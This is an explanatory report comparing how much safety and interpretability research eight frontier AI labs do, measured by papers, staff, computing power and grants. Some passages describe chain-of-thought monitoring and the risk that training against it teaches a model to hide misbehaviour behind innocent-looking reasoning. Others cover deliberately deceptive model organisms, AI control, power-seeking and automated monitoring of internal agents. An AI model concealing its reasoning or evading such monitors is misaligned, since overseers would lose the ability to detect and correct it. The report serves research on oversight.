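# How much safety and interpretability research the frontier AI labs do, and how it differs between them

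## The labs, the research and what can be measured

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train AI models that are among the most capable of the day. These models learn from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, so even their developers cannot easily predict how a model will behave in a new situation. Technical safety research is meant to keep the models from causing large-scale harm, whether because people misuse them or because the models pursue aims their developers did not intend. It excludes ordinary product moderation and work on hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots make with confidence. Universities, governments and charities also fund safety research, but the labs have the strongest models, which makes their choices especially important.

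The founders of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI were motivated partly by a wish to reduce large-scale AI risk, Delaney, Guest and Williams note in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a survey for the think tank IAPS. They add that such companies may follow profit more closely as the stakes grow. This raises the questions of how much safety effort differs between the labs, and whether it is spread across different approaches or concentrated in a few. The spread matters because nobody yet knows which approach will work. Delaney and colleagues would like outside funders to support different approaches from those the labs pursue, so that the failure of one method does not leave everyone exposed.

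### The developers

Five of the eight developers compared here belong to American companies. Anthropic sells the Claude models and is a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' profit. It applied in October 2026 to list its shares on Nasdaq, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is also a public benefit corporation, and a nonprofit foundation controls it. Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and builds the Gemini models. It took its present form in April 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with a second in-house group, Google Brain. Meta, the owner of Facebook, used to promote models that anyone could download but now keeps some of its models closed. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of Grok, has belonged to his rocket firm SpaceX since February 2026 and now goes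 by SpaceXAI, though this report uses the older name. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) describes agreements under which Anthropic will pay xAI up to $120.5 billion for computing power.

The other three are Chinese. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, the numbers that make up a trained network, so that outsiders can run and study them. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, does the same with many of its Qwen models, but TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) records that it withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max in November 2026. Z.ai also releases its strongest models openly. Companies can also drop out of the frontier group. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten in April 2026, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has outside experts grade AI companies, chose which companies to include. The institute's *AI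 Safety Index* (2026) kept DeepSeek in for one more round because of its continued investment.

### The main kinds of safety research

*Interpretability* researchers try to work out what a model computes by examining its activations, the long series of numbers a neural network produces from each input before it outputs a word. If a school uses a model to mark essays and one pupil scores badly, the mark alone doesn't show whether the model reacted to a weak argument or to bad spelling. An interpretability researcher looks for the answer in the activations. Mechanistic interpretability is the most ambitious branch of the field because it seeks the actual steps of the computation. One of its tools is the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a sum of features that a person can hope to understand.

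*Scalable oversight* is the search for ways to supervise AI systems on work that people cannot easily check. Labs train their chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate answers and training makes the kind they approve of more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. In a proposal known as debate, two copies of a model criticise each other's reasoning to help a person decide between them. Another method reduces the reliance on human judgement by having a model grade answers against a written list of principles. Delaney and colleagues also describe experiments in which a weak model evaluates a far stronger one, to prepare for a time when people must supervise systems more able than themselves.

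Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Chain-of-thought monitoring* means reading that text, often with the help of another model, to spot bad intentions or mistakes. OpenAI uses such a monitor on the AI agents that write code inside the company. It reads the full record of each session, including the reasoning, and alerts staff to actions that may conflict with the user's intent or break security rules. However, penalising suspicious reasoning during training may teach a model to write innocent-looking reasoning while it continues to misbehave. OpenAI and Z.ai both told the Future of Life Institute that developers should therefore be cautious with such training.

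A *model organism*, a term borrowed from biology, is an AI model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a flaw, such as deceptiveness. Because they know what the flaw is, they can measure how well a detection method finds it. But a planted flaw may not resemble one that arises unintentionally in ordinary training, so a method that catches the first may miss the second.

A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model could help with, or carry out, serious harm such as a cyberattack. A model may be able to do what it refuses to do, so testers try to draw out its full ability. OpenAI, for example, tested "helpful-only" versions of GPT-5.5, which lack the usual training to refuse. A human uplift trial goes further by measuring, in a controlled experiment, how much a model adds to what people could do by themselves. The results matter most where a lab has a safety framework,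 meaning published rules on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a danger threshold.

*Safeguards against misuse* keep people from using a capable model to do harm. A lab can filter out dangerous requests and check who is asking. For this reason, Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while Claude Mythos 5.2 is available only to organisations that Anthropic has verified, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026).

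These six kinds overlap, and there are other ways to divide the field. Delaney and colleagues used eleven categories, one of which was the risks that arise when AI systems interact with each other. They found no papers in scope on those risks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024.

### Four meanings of investment

When a lab claims to invest in safety, it may mean the safety papers it publishes or the staff, computing power or money it gives to the work. Any of these can increase while the others stay the same.

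Papers are the easiest output to count, because anyone can check the list, but the count misses any safeguard that a lab builds and uses without ever describing it. Labs have good reasons not to publish some work. A paper on how a filter works may help people get round it, and a safety technique that also makes models more capable would help competitors. Sometimes nobody wants the trouble of writing a paper. Counting rules exclude more work. Delaney and colleagues counted a paper only if it appeared on a company's website or its first author listed the company as an affiliation, so they could miss a study whose second author worked at a lab. They also left out research that wasn't published as a paper, which is a growing problem now that Anthropic and OpenAI both run blogs for their alignment research (alignment is the part of safety concerned with getting a model to pursue the aims its developers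 intend). Paper counts also give a short note the same weight as a study that took a year.

Staff numbers are a better measure of sustained effort than publication counts, since labs employ researchers whether or not they publish, but it is hard to know whom to count. A lab can appear to have cut safety staff when it has only renamed a team or moved its members into product groups where they do the same work. OpenAI ended its Superalignment team in 2024, but in 2026 it still listed mechanistic interpretability, oversight and alignment evaluations among the work of its safety teams. This doesn't show whether more or fewer people do that work than before. A headcount also omits outsiders. Anthropic's fellows programme, for example, funds and mentors people for four months of safety research, and their results may depend on the lab as much as its employees' results do.

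Computing power is the resource that safety research most directly shares with capability research. A lab that gives its safety researchers few chips limits the experiments they can run on its largest models, however many people it hires. But improving interpretability techniques does not require the largest models, so a lab could do that work very well with few chips. The computing power a lab uses for safety can also overstate how much research it does. For example, OpenAI's monitor for coding agents uses a frontier-class model at its highest reasoning effort across all the company's standard internal deployments. Running the monitor must consume a good deal of computing power, but it is a safety measure rather than research.

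Published spending figures are mostly pledges and grants, and they seldom show how much safety research a lab does. The OpenAI Foundation has committed an initial $25 billion to two areas, which are health and curing diseases, and technical solutions to "AI resilience". Only the second relates to AI safety, and it includes work such as industry standards as well as safety research. Spending also depends on prices. If one lab pays its researchers twice what another does, it spends twice as much to employ the same number.

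### Why the estimates come from outside

The eight labs do not publish comparable audited safety budgets. Anthropic's stock-market filing made its accounts public in October 2026. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, or 55% of revenue. This total does not separate safety experiments from everything else.

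In an April 2026 questionnaire, the Future of Life Institute asked nine companies how many full-time technical staff they had on each safety research team. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai returned the questionnaire, but only Z.ai gave a staff figure. xAI, which had answered earlier rounds, did not reply, and neither did DeepSeek or Alibaba. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it and often cannot distinguish a lab with poor safety practices from one that discloses little. A blank entry in a comparison of labs may therefore mean either that a lab does no work in that area or that it did not answer.

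What a company discloses also depends on why it is disclosing it. A company filling in a graded safety questionnaire has reason to list everything it can, while one writing to investors has reason to sound frugal and normal. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that Anthropic was downplaying both the danger of its technology and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, the same company could appear more or less committed to safety depending on which document one reads.

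### Where safety ends and the product begins

The last difficulty, which better disclosure would not remove, is that people don't agree on what counts as safety research. Delaney and colleagues state that no clear boundary separates it from research that makes models more capable. Their best example is RLHF, which researchers first developed as a safety technique. It also made chatbots far more helpful, so it became part of how companies build the product. Research on better human feedback, which includes both RLHF and the more speculative forms of scalable oversight, was the largest category in the survey, with 31 of the 80 papers. A critic who regards much of that category as product development would count considerably fewer safety papers in the same list.

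Misuse filters make safety work even harder to separate from commercial work. Anthropic claims that the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on the previous version and block fewer harmless requests, as Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*. Making the filter more precise served both safety and paying customers, so the engineers' wages can't be divided between the two. A filter's purpose offers some guidance, since blocking bioweapon instructions guards against large-scale harm and blocking swearing does not, but one team may well build both kinds of filter.

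The Future of Life Institute uses two definitions of safety research. Its list of papers includes anything that could plausibly help to avert large-scale harm from misuse or misalignment, but excludes capability research, papers on hallucinations and the model cards that companies publish with new releases. In its questionnaire, the Institute asks companies to separate "immediate product safety", which covers RLHF, filters and defences against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards), from forward-looking research such as interpretability and model organisms. For some labs, the choice of definition greatly affects the count of safety staff. Z.ai reported one team, its Safety Center, with ten or more technical staff who work on jailbreaks, filters and similar controls. That is a small safety staff if product safety counts, but if only forward-looking research counts, Z.ai reported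 no safety researchers.

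## Counts of published safety papers

The definition of safety research matters most when deciding which papers to count. The AI Safety Index uses the list that covers the most frontier labs. For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute counted safety papers published from January 2023 through May 2026 by nine companies, the eight developers already introduced and the French company Mistral. Anthropic published the most, and the institute found no qualifying papers from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral.

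| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All nine | 22 | 40 | 41 | 24 | 127 |

Zach Stein-Perlman built most of the list for AI Lab Watch, his website tracking the safety practices of AI companies. His part covers work up to July 2025. The institute's staff then added work published up to 31 May 2026 and searched for papers by xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral, which he had not covered. A paper qualifies if it could plausibly help avert large-scale harm. The institute's examples include mechanistic interpretability, scalable oversight, model organisms and dangerous-capability evaluations. Code, data and model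 weights can also qualify, although labs nearly always release these with a paper.

"Plausibly" leaves a lot to the compiler's judgement. In his notes on an early version, *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024*, Stein-Perlman acknowledged that his choices about what to include were somewhat inconsistent and that the spreadsheet was unreliable. The totals for past years have since changed. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) credited Anthropic with 12 papers for 2023 and OpenAI with 7 for 2024. A year later, Anthropic's count for 2023 was 7 and OpenAI's for 2024 was 12, which moved OpenAI from third place for 2024 to first. The new table includes no explanation for the changes.

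A count of zero means only that the compilers found no paper that met the rule. For example, Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, publishes safety research, but the Future of Life Institute noted in 2025 that he does not publish it formally for the company.

### How concentrated the output is

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI together published 114 of the 127 papers, or 90%. That percentage would be the same if one of them had written nearly everything, so the effective number of labs, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares of output, is also useful. It would be nine if nine labs published equally, and one if a single lab published everything. Economists use the same sum of squares to measure market concentration.

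The effective number of labs, which the institute does not publish, can be calculated from its table. Anthropic's share is 46 out of 127 papers, or 0.362, and the square of that is 0.131. The squared shares of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba are 0.099, 0.049, 0.005 and 0.001, and the labs without papers add nothing. The squares sum to about 0.285, and the reciprocal of that sum gives an effective number of about 3.5. The output is therefore about as concentrated as if three or four equally productive labs wrote all the papers.

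The same arithmetic gives about 2.2 for 2023, 3.9 for 2024, 3.0 for 2025 and 3.9 for the first five months of 2026. The 2023 figure is low because Google DeepMind published 13 of the 22 papers, and the 2025 figure dipped because Anthropic published 20 of the 41. The yearly counts are too small to show a trend, since one or two papers can noticeably change the result. If Meta had published one paper in early 2026 instead of three, the 2026 figure would be 3.5 instead of 3.9.

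The figure for the whole period is steadier, but it also depends on the edition. The totals in the 2025 index were 32 for Anthropic, 28 for Google DeepMind, 12 for OpenAI and 6 for Meta, which gives an effective number of 3.1. Most of the difference between the editions comes from OpenAI, whose total more than doubled because of both new papers and the recount of 2024.

### What the papers were about

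The effective number of labs does not depend on what the papers are about, so it is the same whether three labs all work on one method or each try a different one. Delaney and colleagues sorted papers by approach in their survey of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The survey ends in July 2024, so it is now mainly a record of the field at that time. They went through the companies' websites by hand and searched a preprint server, where researchers post papers before formal publication, for titles with safety-related terms. They assigned each of the 80 papers to the one approach that fitted it best.

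Human feedback had 31 papers, as already mentioned, and mechanistic interpretability had 19. A further 10 dealt with robustness, which means keeping a model reliable when it receives unusual inputs, and 9 with safety evaluations. The other five approaches that had any papers had only 11 between them:

- 3 on whether models seek power
- 3 on making models honest about what they believe
- 2 on unlearning, or making a model deliberately worse at dangerous tasks
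- 2 on systems that are safe by design, for example because of a mathematical proof
- 1 on model organisms

The two approaches with no papers were AI control and research on the risks from interacting AI systems. AI control is the search for ways to limit the damage a model can do even if it does not share its developer's aims.

Some accounts of the survey by Delaney and colleagues give 61 papers in eight approaches instead of 80 in nine. The smaller figures come from the original version, which left out relevant papers from the preprint server because of a fault in the code. Almost a quarter of the papers in the final survey were missing from the first one. The corrected version was finished on 25 September 2024, but the think tank's web page for the survey still has the old numbers.

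Delaney and colleagues also thought companies had little to gain from research on model organisms, interacting AI systems or safety by design, so these approaches might progress slowly unless governments, charities or universities supported them. This now looks too pessimistic, at least for model organisms. In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute lists model organisms and AI control among the topics of Anthropic's fellows programme. Mentors from all three labs cover the same two topics at MATS, an independent programme that trains new safety researchers.

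### A wider definition of safety

Anthropic no longer leads when safety research includes the everyday harms of AI products. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. Strauss and colleagues searched these for words such as "safety", "bias" and "privacy", which cut the set roughly in half. They then had a language model check the remaining titles and abstracts, which left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities.

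Google DeepMind published more safety papers than any of the six universities. It must also have published more than Anthropic, because the universities averaged 73 safety papers each, while Anthropic had only 62 papers on generative AI of any kind. Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for joint papers in these counts.

Strauss and colleagues count much research that the Future of Life Institute leaves out, including work on privacy, policy, bias against particular groups of people and, in some cases, hallucinations. The institute's narrower rule is better for comparing how much labs do to prevent large-scale harm, because a lab could score highly on the wider measure with studies unrelated to catastrophe.

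But Strauss and colleagues object to the narrow view. They found that only 4% of the companies' papers, and 6% of the universities', dealt with high-stakes uses and risks of products already on the market, such as medical advice, misinformation and persuasion. They think the companies neglect these subjects partly because the findings could hurt sales and partly because many safety researchers worry more about hypothetical future disasters. If they are right, a lab could rank first on the institute's list and still know little about the harm its chatbot is doing now.

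### Why Anthropic's count rose while its share fell

Anthropic published 7 safety papers in 2023 and 20 in 2025, according to the institute's tally. But *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a blog post from January 2026, reports a marked decline in the share of Anthropic's publications that concern safety. It analyzes 59 posts from OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 from Anthropic's since 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. The author gave each title to one of Google's Gemini models, which estimated how likely the work was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. The author then rounded each estimate to a yes or a no and fitted a curve for each company over time.

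The safety share fell clearly at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind. The author concluded that someone judging Anthropic and OpenAI only by their current output might rank them equally, and that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company dates mostly from around 2023.

The two results are consistent because one is a count and the other is a share. If a company publishes 10 items in one year, 8 of them on safety, and 40 items two years later, 20 of them on safety, its safety output has more than doubled while the safety share has dropped from 80% to 50%. Something similar may have happened at Anthropic as it grew from a small research company into a large business with more products to write about. The post suggests a similar explanation, that the staff who work on capabilities may simply have become more vocal.

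The choice of web pages may also explain some of the decline. Anthropic publishes many of its alignment results only on a separate blog, so a search of its main research page misses them. Google DeepMind's share is low partly because the company does a lot of scientific research that has little to do with chatbots. Its papers on subjects such as biology and weather lower the percentage of safety papers without taking anyone away from work on Gemini.

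A larger problem is that labs keep much of their capability research secret. If a lab publishes half of its safety work and a tenth of its capability work, safety will make up a much larger share of its papers than of its research. No analysis of public titles can correct for this. The decline in Anthropic's share is therefore poor evidence that it has cut back on safety research, and the rise in OpenAI's share is equally poor evidence that it has shifted resources towards safety.

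### Joint papers and blog posts

Many papers have authors at both a lab and a university, and each count treats these papers differently. If a Berkeley student were first author of a paper with two Berkeley colleagues and one Google DeepMind researcher, Strauss and colleagues would credit Google DeepMind with a quarter of a paper. Delaney and colleagues would give the company no credit unless it had put the paper on its website. Stein-Perlman would probably leave the paper out, because he mostly ignored collaborations with outsiders, a policy he described as "pretty bad". The blog post's count would include it as a whole paper if it appeared in Google DeepMind's index.

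The method of crediting co-authored papers changes the counts considerably. When Strauss and colleagues divided the credit by author, the companies' total fell from 383 safety papers to 255. The Future of Life Institute's tally probably undercounts the safety research of any lab that does much of it with universities.

Companies also differ in what they call a paper. Anthropic's interpretability team publishes informal notes called "Circuits Updates", which Delaney and colleagues included because the company's website labelled them as papers. In an online discussion of the survey, a reader who knew Google DeepMind's interpretability work estimated that the data missed about half of it. Delaney and colleagues replied that most of the missing papers had neither a matching keyword in the title nor a link on the company's website. They acknowledged this limitation but declined to add the papers,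 because a special search for one company would have been unfair to the others. The survey's count of 19 interpretability papers is therefore probably too low, and the method may have undercounted Google DeepMind's papers more than Anthropic's.

For 2023 and 2024, the institute lists 56 papers from the three labs that Delaney and colleagues surveyed, or about 2.3 a month, close to the survey's 2.6. This similarity is limited evidence that the counts are complete, because Stein-Perlman built his list partly on the survey, and Strauss and colleagues used its data to fill in papers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Any paper the survey missed was therefore more likely to be missing from the later counts too.

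### The missing measure of quality

Stein-Perlman planned to have safety researchers score every paper so he could compare the labs on quality as well as quantity, but he gave up, largely because he expected to struggle to find scorers. He also doubted that the totals fairly measured a company's merit. He argued that a small lab deserves more credit than a large one for the same number of papers, but that lab size is hard to measure. He also thought most of the credit should go to the researchers. In his view, a lab helps by paying them and giving them access to powerful models, and does harm when it makes them publish less.

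Citations, the number of times other papers refer to a piece of research, are a rough substitute for expert scores. By this measure, Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more influence on safety and reliability research than any of the six universities. But a citation total can depend heavily on a single paper. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that their data seem to lack the roughly 13,000 citations of OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They credit OpenAI with 17,709 citations for all its generative AI research. A critic might not count the missing paper as safety research, though, because it is about RLHF.

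Publication policy also affects the totals. Strauss and colleagues found signs that many institutions published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. They cite reporting that the company may be holding back papers for competitive reasons. In the institute's tally, Google DeepMind's safety papers fell from 13 in 2023 to 9 in 2025. Its researchers may have done less safety work, but they may equally have done the same amount and been allowed to publish less of it.

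### How the tally compares with the institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's overall scores for safety practices use a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The table lists them with the paper counts and the grades for "existential safety", a company's preparedness for extreme risks from future AI systems.

| Developer | Safety papers | Overall score | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 2.66 | D+ |
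| Google DeepMind | 40 | 2.01 | D |
| OpenAI | 28 | 2.28 | D+ |
| Meta | 9 | 1.32 | F |
| Alibaba | 4 | 0.87 | F |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0.88 | F |
| xAI | 0 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0 | 0.33 | F |

The companies with the most papers also have the best scores, but the paper count is one of the inputs to those scores, so they don't independently confirm that the count measures commitment to safety. Seven outside experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators in six areas. Published safety research is one of the four indicators for existential safety, along with a company's strategy, its internal monitoring and its support for outside researchers. The Future of Life Institute set no fixed weights within an area, and the overall score is the average of the six areas. If the reviewers had weighted the four indicators equally, the paper count would have determined about 4% of the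 overall score.

The direct effect is therefore small, but there is also an indirect one. The grades rest largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A company that publishes more gives the reviewers more to credit in several areas, so if two companies did the same research, the more open one would have both a higher paper count and a higher grade.

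The exceptions to the general pattern show that the reviewers did not grade by the number of papers. OpenAI published 12 fewer papers than Google DeepMind but has a higher overall score. It also scored higher on existential safety, the one area where the number of papers counts directly. Z.ai had no papers and Alibaba had four, yet their overall scores are almost identical.

The reviewers also did not think that publishing many papers was enough. Anthropic had 46 but received only a D+ for existential safety. The reviewers ranked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind above the other labs in this area only because of their research records and their support for outside researchers, and found that none of the three had an explicit safety strategy. One reviewer criticised the reliance on interpretability because "detection is not prevention". On that view, more papers on detecting a model's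 bad intentions would do little to improve a lab's grade.

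## Staff, computing power and money

The largest labs don't publish how many safety researchers they employ, though those figures would be a useful check on the paper tally. The available estimates come from journalists, former employees and firms that search the web for staff profiles.

### The Bloomberg estimate

Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, identified 373 people who worked full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4%. The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson had asked it to investigate after the labs declined to give her staff numbers. She reported the results in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), which Mint reprinted as *Do AI companies care about safety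 as much as they claim to?*

Many of the 373 probably do no technical safety research. Glass.ai looked for anyone who might work on making AI safe for users, including people who secure the models or try to stop chatbots from harming users' mental health. It also included fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws. But a web search misses employees who have no public profile or don't mention safety in it, so nobody outside the labs knows whether the estimate is too high or too low.

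OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, but none offered a better number. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams' work, and that the figure of 119 for its safety staff "materially understates" the true one. This may well be right, but when a company counts safety as part of everyone's job, its number depends largely on how it chooses to count. xAI did not respond.

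The column gives no separate figures for the other three labs, which together must have had 254 safety staff. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an online summary of the column, adds that OpenAI has roughly 200 and xAI two or three, without naming a source for either number. If both came from the same count as the 373, Google DeepMind would have about 50, fewer than half as many as Anthropic, despite publishing almost as many safety papers. But it is at least as likely that the numbers come from different counts with different definitions, which would make this subtraction invalid.

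Olson considers the low percentage a sign that safety is a lower priority than the labs claim. But a share of staff, like a share of papers, can fall because the rest of the company grows. Mentat mentions a report that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce in 2026, which would roughly halve its safety share unless it also hired more safety staff.

Olson argues that companies get a great deal of publicity from projects with few staff. Some of Olson's examples also suggest that small teams can achieve a lot, which makes headcount a poor guide to results. Roughly a dozen of Google DeepMind's 4,000 or so staff did most of the work on protein folding that led to a Nobel Prize for its chief executive, Demis Hassabis. One person was the main author of Anthropic's constitution, the 84 pages of moral guidelines for Claude. Headcount is probably a better guide to routine safety work, because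 a dozen people could make a breakthrough in interpretability but would struggle to both test every new model and keep the misuse filters running.

### What the labs and their former staff disclose

Only Z.ai gave the Future of Life Institute a staff figure, but the other companies' answers give some idea of how the labs organise the work:

- Anthropic named teams for alignment science, interpretability, safeguards and "frontier red teaming", which means probing its models for dangerous abilities.
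- OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, among them preparedness, two kinds of interpretability and the automation of alignment research. Johannes Heidecke leads its safety systems work and Mia Glaese leads alignment.
- Meta named one team for preparedness, red teaming and alignment, and another for AI security.
- Google DeepMind left the question about safety teams blank.

These lists don't show how many people work on safety. A team could have three members or sixty, and a company with a long list may only have divided its staff into small groups. OpenAI also mixed teams with projects, so the same person may work on several of the eight it listed. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which did not answer.

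Former employees are another source. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's claim that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Former employees can count colleagues a web search would miss, but may not know who was hired after they left. The claim is also from August 2024, so it is weak evidence of how many safety staff OpenAI has now.

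Counts of the whole field don't fill the gap. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, which estimates how many people work on AI safety, included Google DeepMind but left out Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. A reader objected that the count should include all the frontier labs or none, and the reply promised to add more.

### Job advertisements and transfers

Job listings show what kinds of staff the labs want, even when the labs keep their headcounts secret. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, analyses the leading labs' listings. In early March 2026, research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related work was the largest category at both companies, having grown in a year from 17% to 31% of open roles at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI.

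Denain and Hutcheson do not separate safety research from other research or give a research share for the previous year, so their figures can't show whether safety hiring has risen or fallen. The figures do suggest that safety hiring is small. OpenAI had 21 openings for work on its own computer chips, which was 3% of its listings, so it had about 700 openings. If 7% of those were in research, OpenAI was advertising about 50 research jobs. Only some of these can have been in safety, though the company may have listed other safety jobs under engineering or policy.

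Even a precise count of safety vacancies would be hard to interpret. As Denain and Hutcheson point out, a single advertisement for a research engineer may lead to one hire, ten or none, and a team with 20 openings may be large and growing or may not exist yet. A lab that had already filled its interpretability team would advertise no interpretability jobs. The growth in sales vacancies shows that both companies are expanding their businesses quickly, but not that they are hiring fewer safety researchers.

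A lab can also reassign existing staff. Anthropic said in August 2026 that about 150 product engineers had moved to security, reliability and privacy work. Counting them as safety staff would more than double Glass.ai's estimate of 119 at the company.

But this work is different from safety research. Security engineers keep intruders out of a lab's systems, reliability engineers keep its services running, and privacy engineers protect users' data. Security reduces large-scale risk, since a thief who copied a model's weights could run it without the developer's misuse filters. But it doesn't help anyone find out whether the model has aims its developers did not intend. The transfer is good evidence that Anthropic was willing to take engineers off its products, but not that it had more people working on alignment or interpretability.

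Headcounts will become harder to interpret as AI systems do more of the work, because a few people with plenty of computing power can run a very large monitoring operation. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. An automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. A second system reviews the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person.

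### Computing power

No lab yet regularly reports how much computing power it uses for safety, though Anthropic has come closest. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposed that labs disclose how they allocate computing power, how much of their research AI performs and how well they oversee their AI agents. Anthropic also released its own figures, and Mint reports that the company plans to update them regularly.

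From 13 to 20 July 2026, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety. Safety's share was about 12% for the research and development that AI drives. If the AI-driven work is part of the total, safety's share of the remaining work must have been below 6%.

Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes this as 6 to 12% of the company's computing resources. But both percentages cover only research and development, so they leave out the computing power that runs Claude for customers. Safety's share of Anthropic's total computing power would be smaller unless the company uses a similar share of its customer-facing computing power for safety, for example on misuse filters.

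Anthropic calls the figures conservative, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes the company's caveat that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power. A single week may also be unusual. If a lab started a large training run that week, safety's share of its computing power would fall even if every safety experiment continued as planned. Anthropic itself decided which work counted as safety. It plans to have outside evaluators monitor such measurements, which would make later figures more reliable.

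The percentages are also hard to convert into money. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If all of that had gone to research and development, and the July week had been typical, 6% would have been about $540 million. The real amount was probably much lower, because Anthropic also needs computing power to serve its customers.

Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research in a draft of its stock-market documents seen by Reuters, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The company told investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, and that safety research competes with model development for limited computing power, money and skilled researchers.

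There is no comparable measurement from another lab. OpenAI promised in 2023 to use 20% of its computing power for safety research, but that was a target, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI used a larger share than Anthropic.

Some of the cost of safety wouldn't appear in these figures. Anthropic disclosed in its public filing that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, The Indian Express reports. In the earlier draft, the company told investors that it needs frequent new models to stay competitive, because they drive usage and revenue. A delay can therefore be expensive without adding safety staff or experiments.

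### Money and help for outside researchers

Labs disclose more about the support they give to outsiders. The table shows what the Future of Life Institute found for its July 2026 index. Credits let outsiders use a company's models for free, up to a set value. MATS is a training programme for new safety researchers.

| Developer | Money and credits | Mentoring | Special access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
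| Anthropic | Funding for fellows; usually $1,000 in credits | Own fellowships; MATS | A few testing partners before release |
| OpenAI | $7.5 million for the Alignment Project; up to $1,000 in credits | MATS | Trusted outside assessors |
| Google DeepMind | Reported fund of $5 million to $15 million a year | MATS | Possible for recipients of the fund |
| Meta | None found | None found | Outside evaluators before release |
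| xAI | None found | None found | None found |
| DeepSeek | None found | None found | Downloadable weights, including versions saved during training |
| Alibaba, Z.ai | None found | None found | Downloadable weights |

The Google DeepMind figure is uncertain because the institute links to a third-party directory of grants for it, not to a company announcement. The evidence for OpenAI's grant is stronger because OpenAI announced it.

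The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, set up the Alignment Project to pay for alignment research by independent researchers around the world. OpenAI committed $7.5 million to it in February 2026. That is less than 0.04% of OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year), which had passed $20 billion by the end of 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026).

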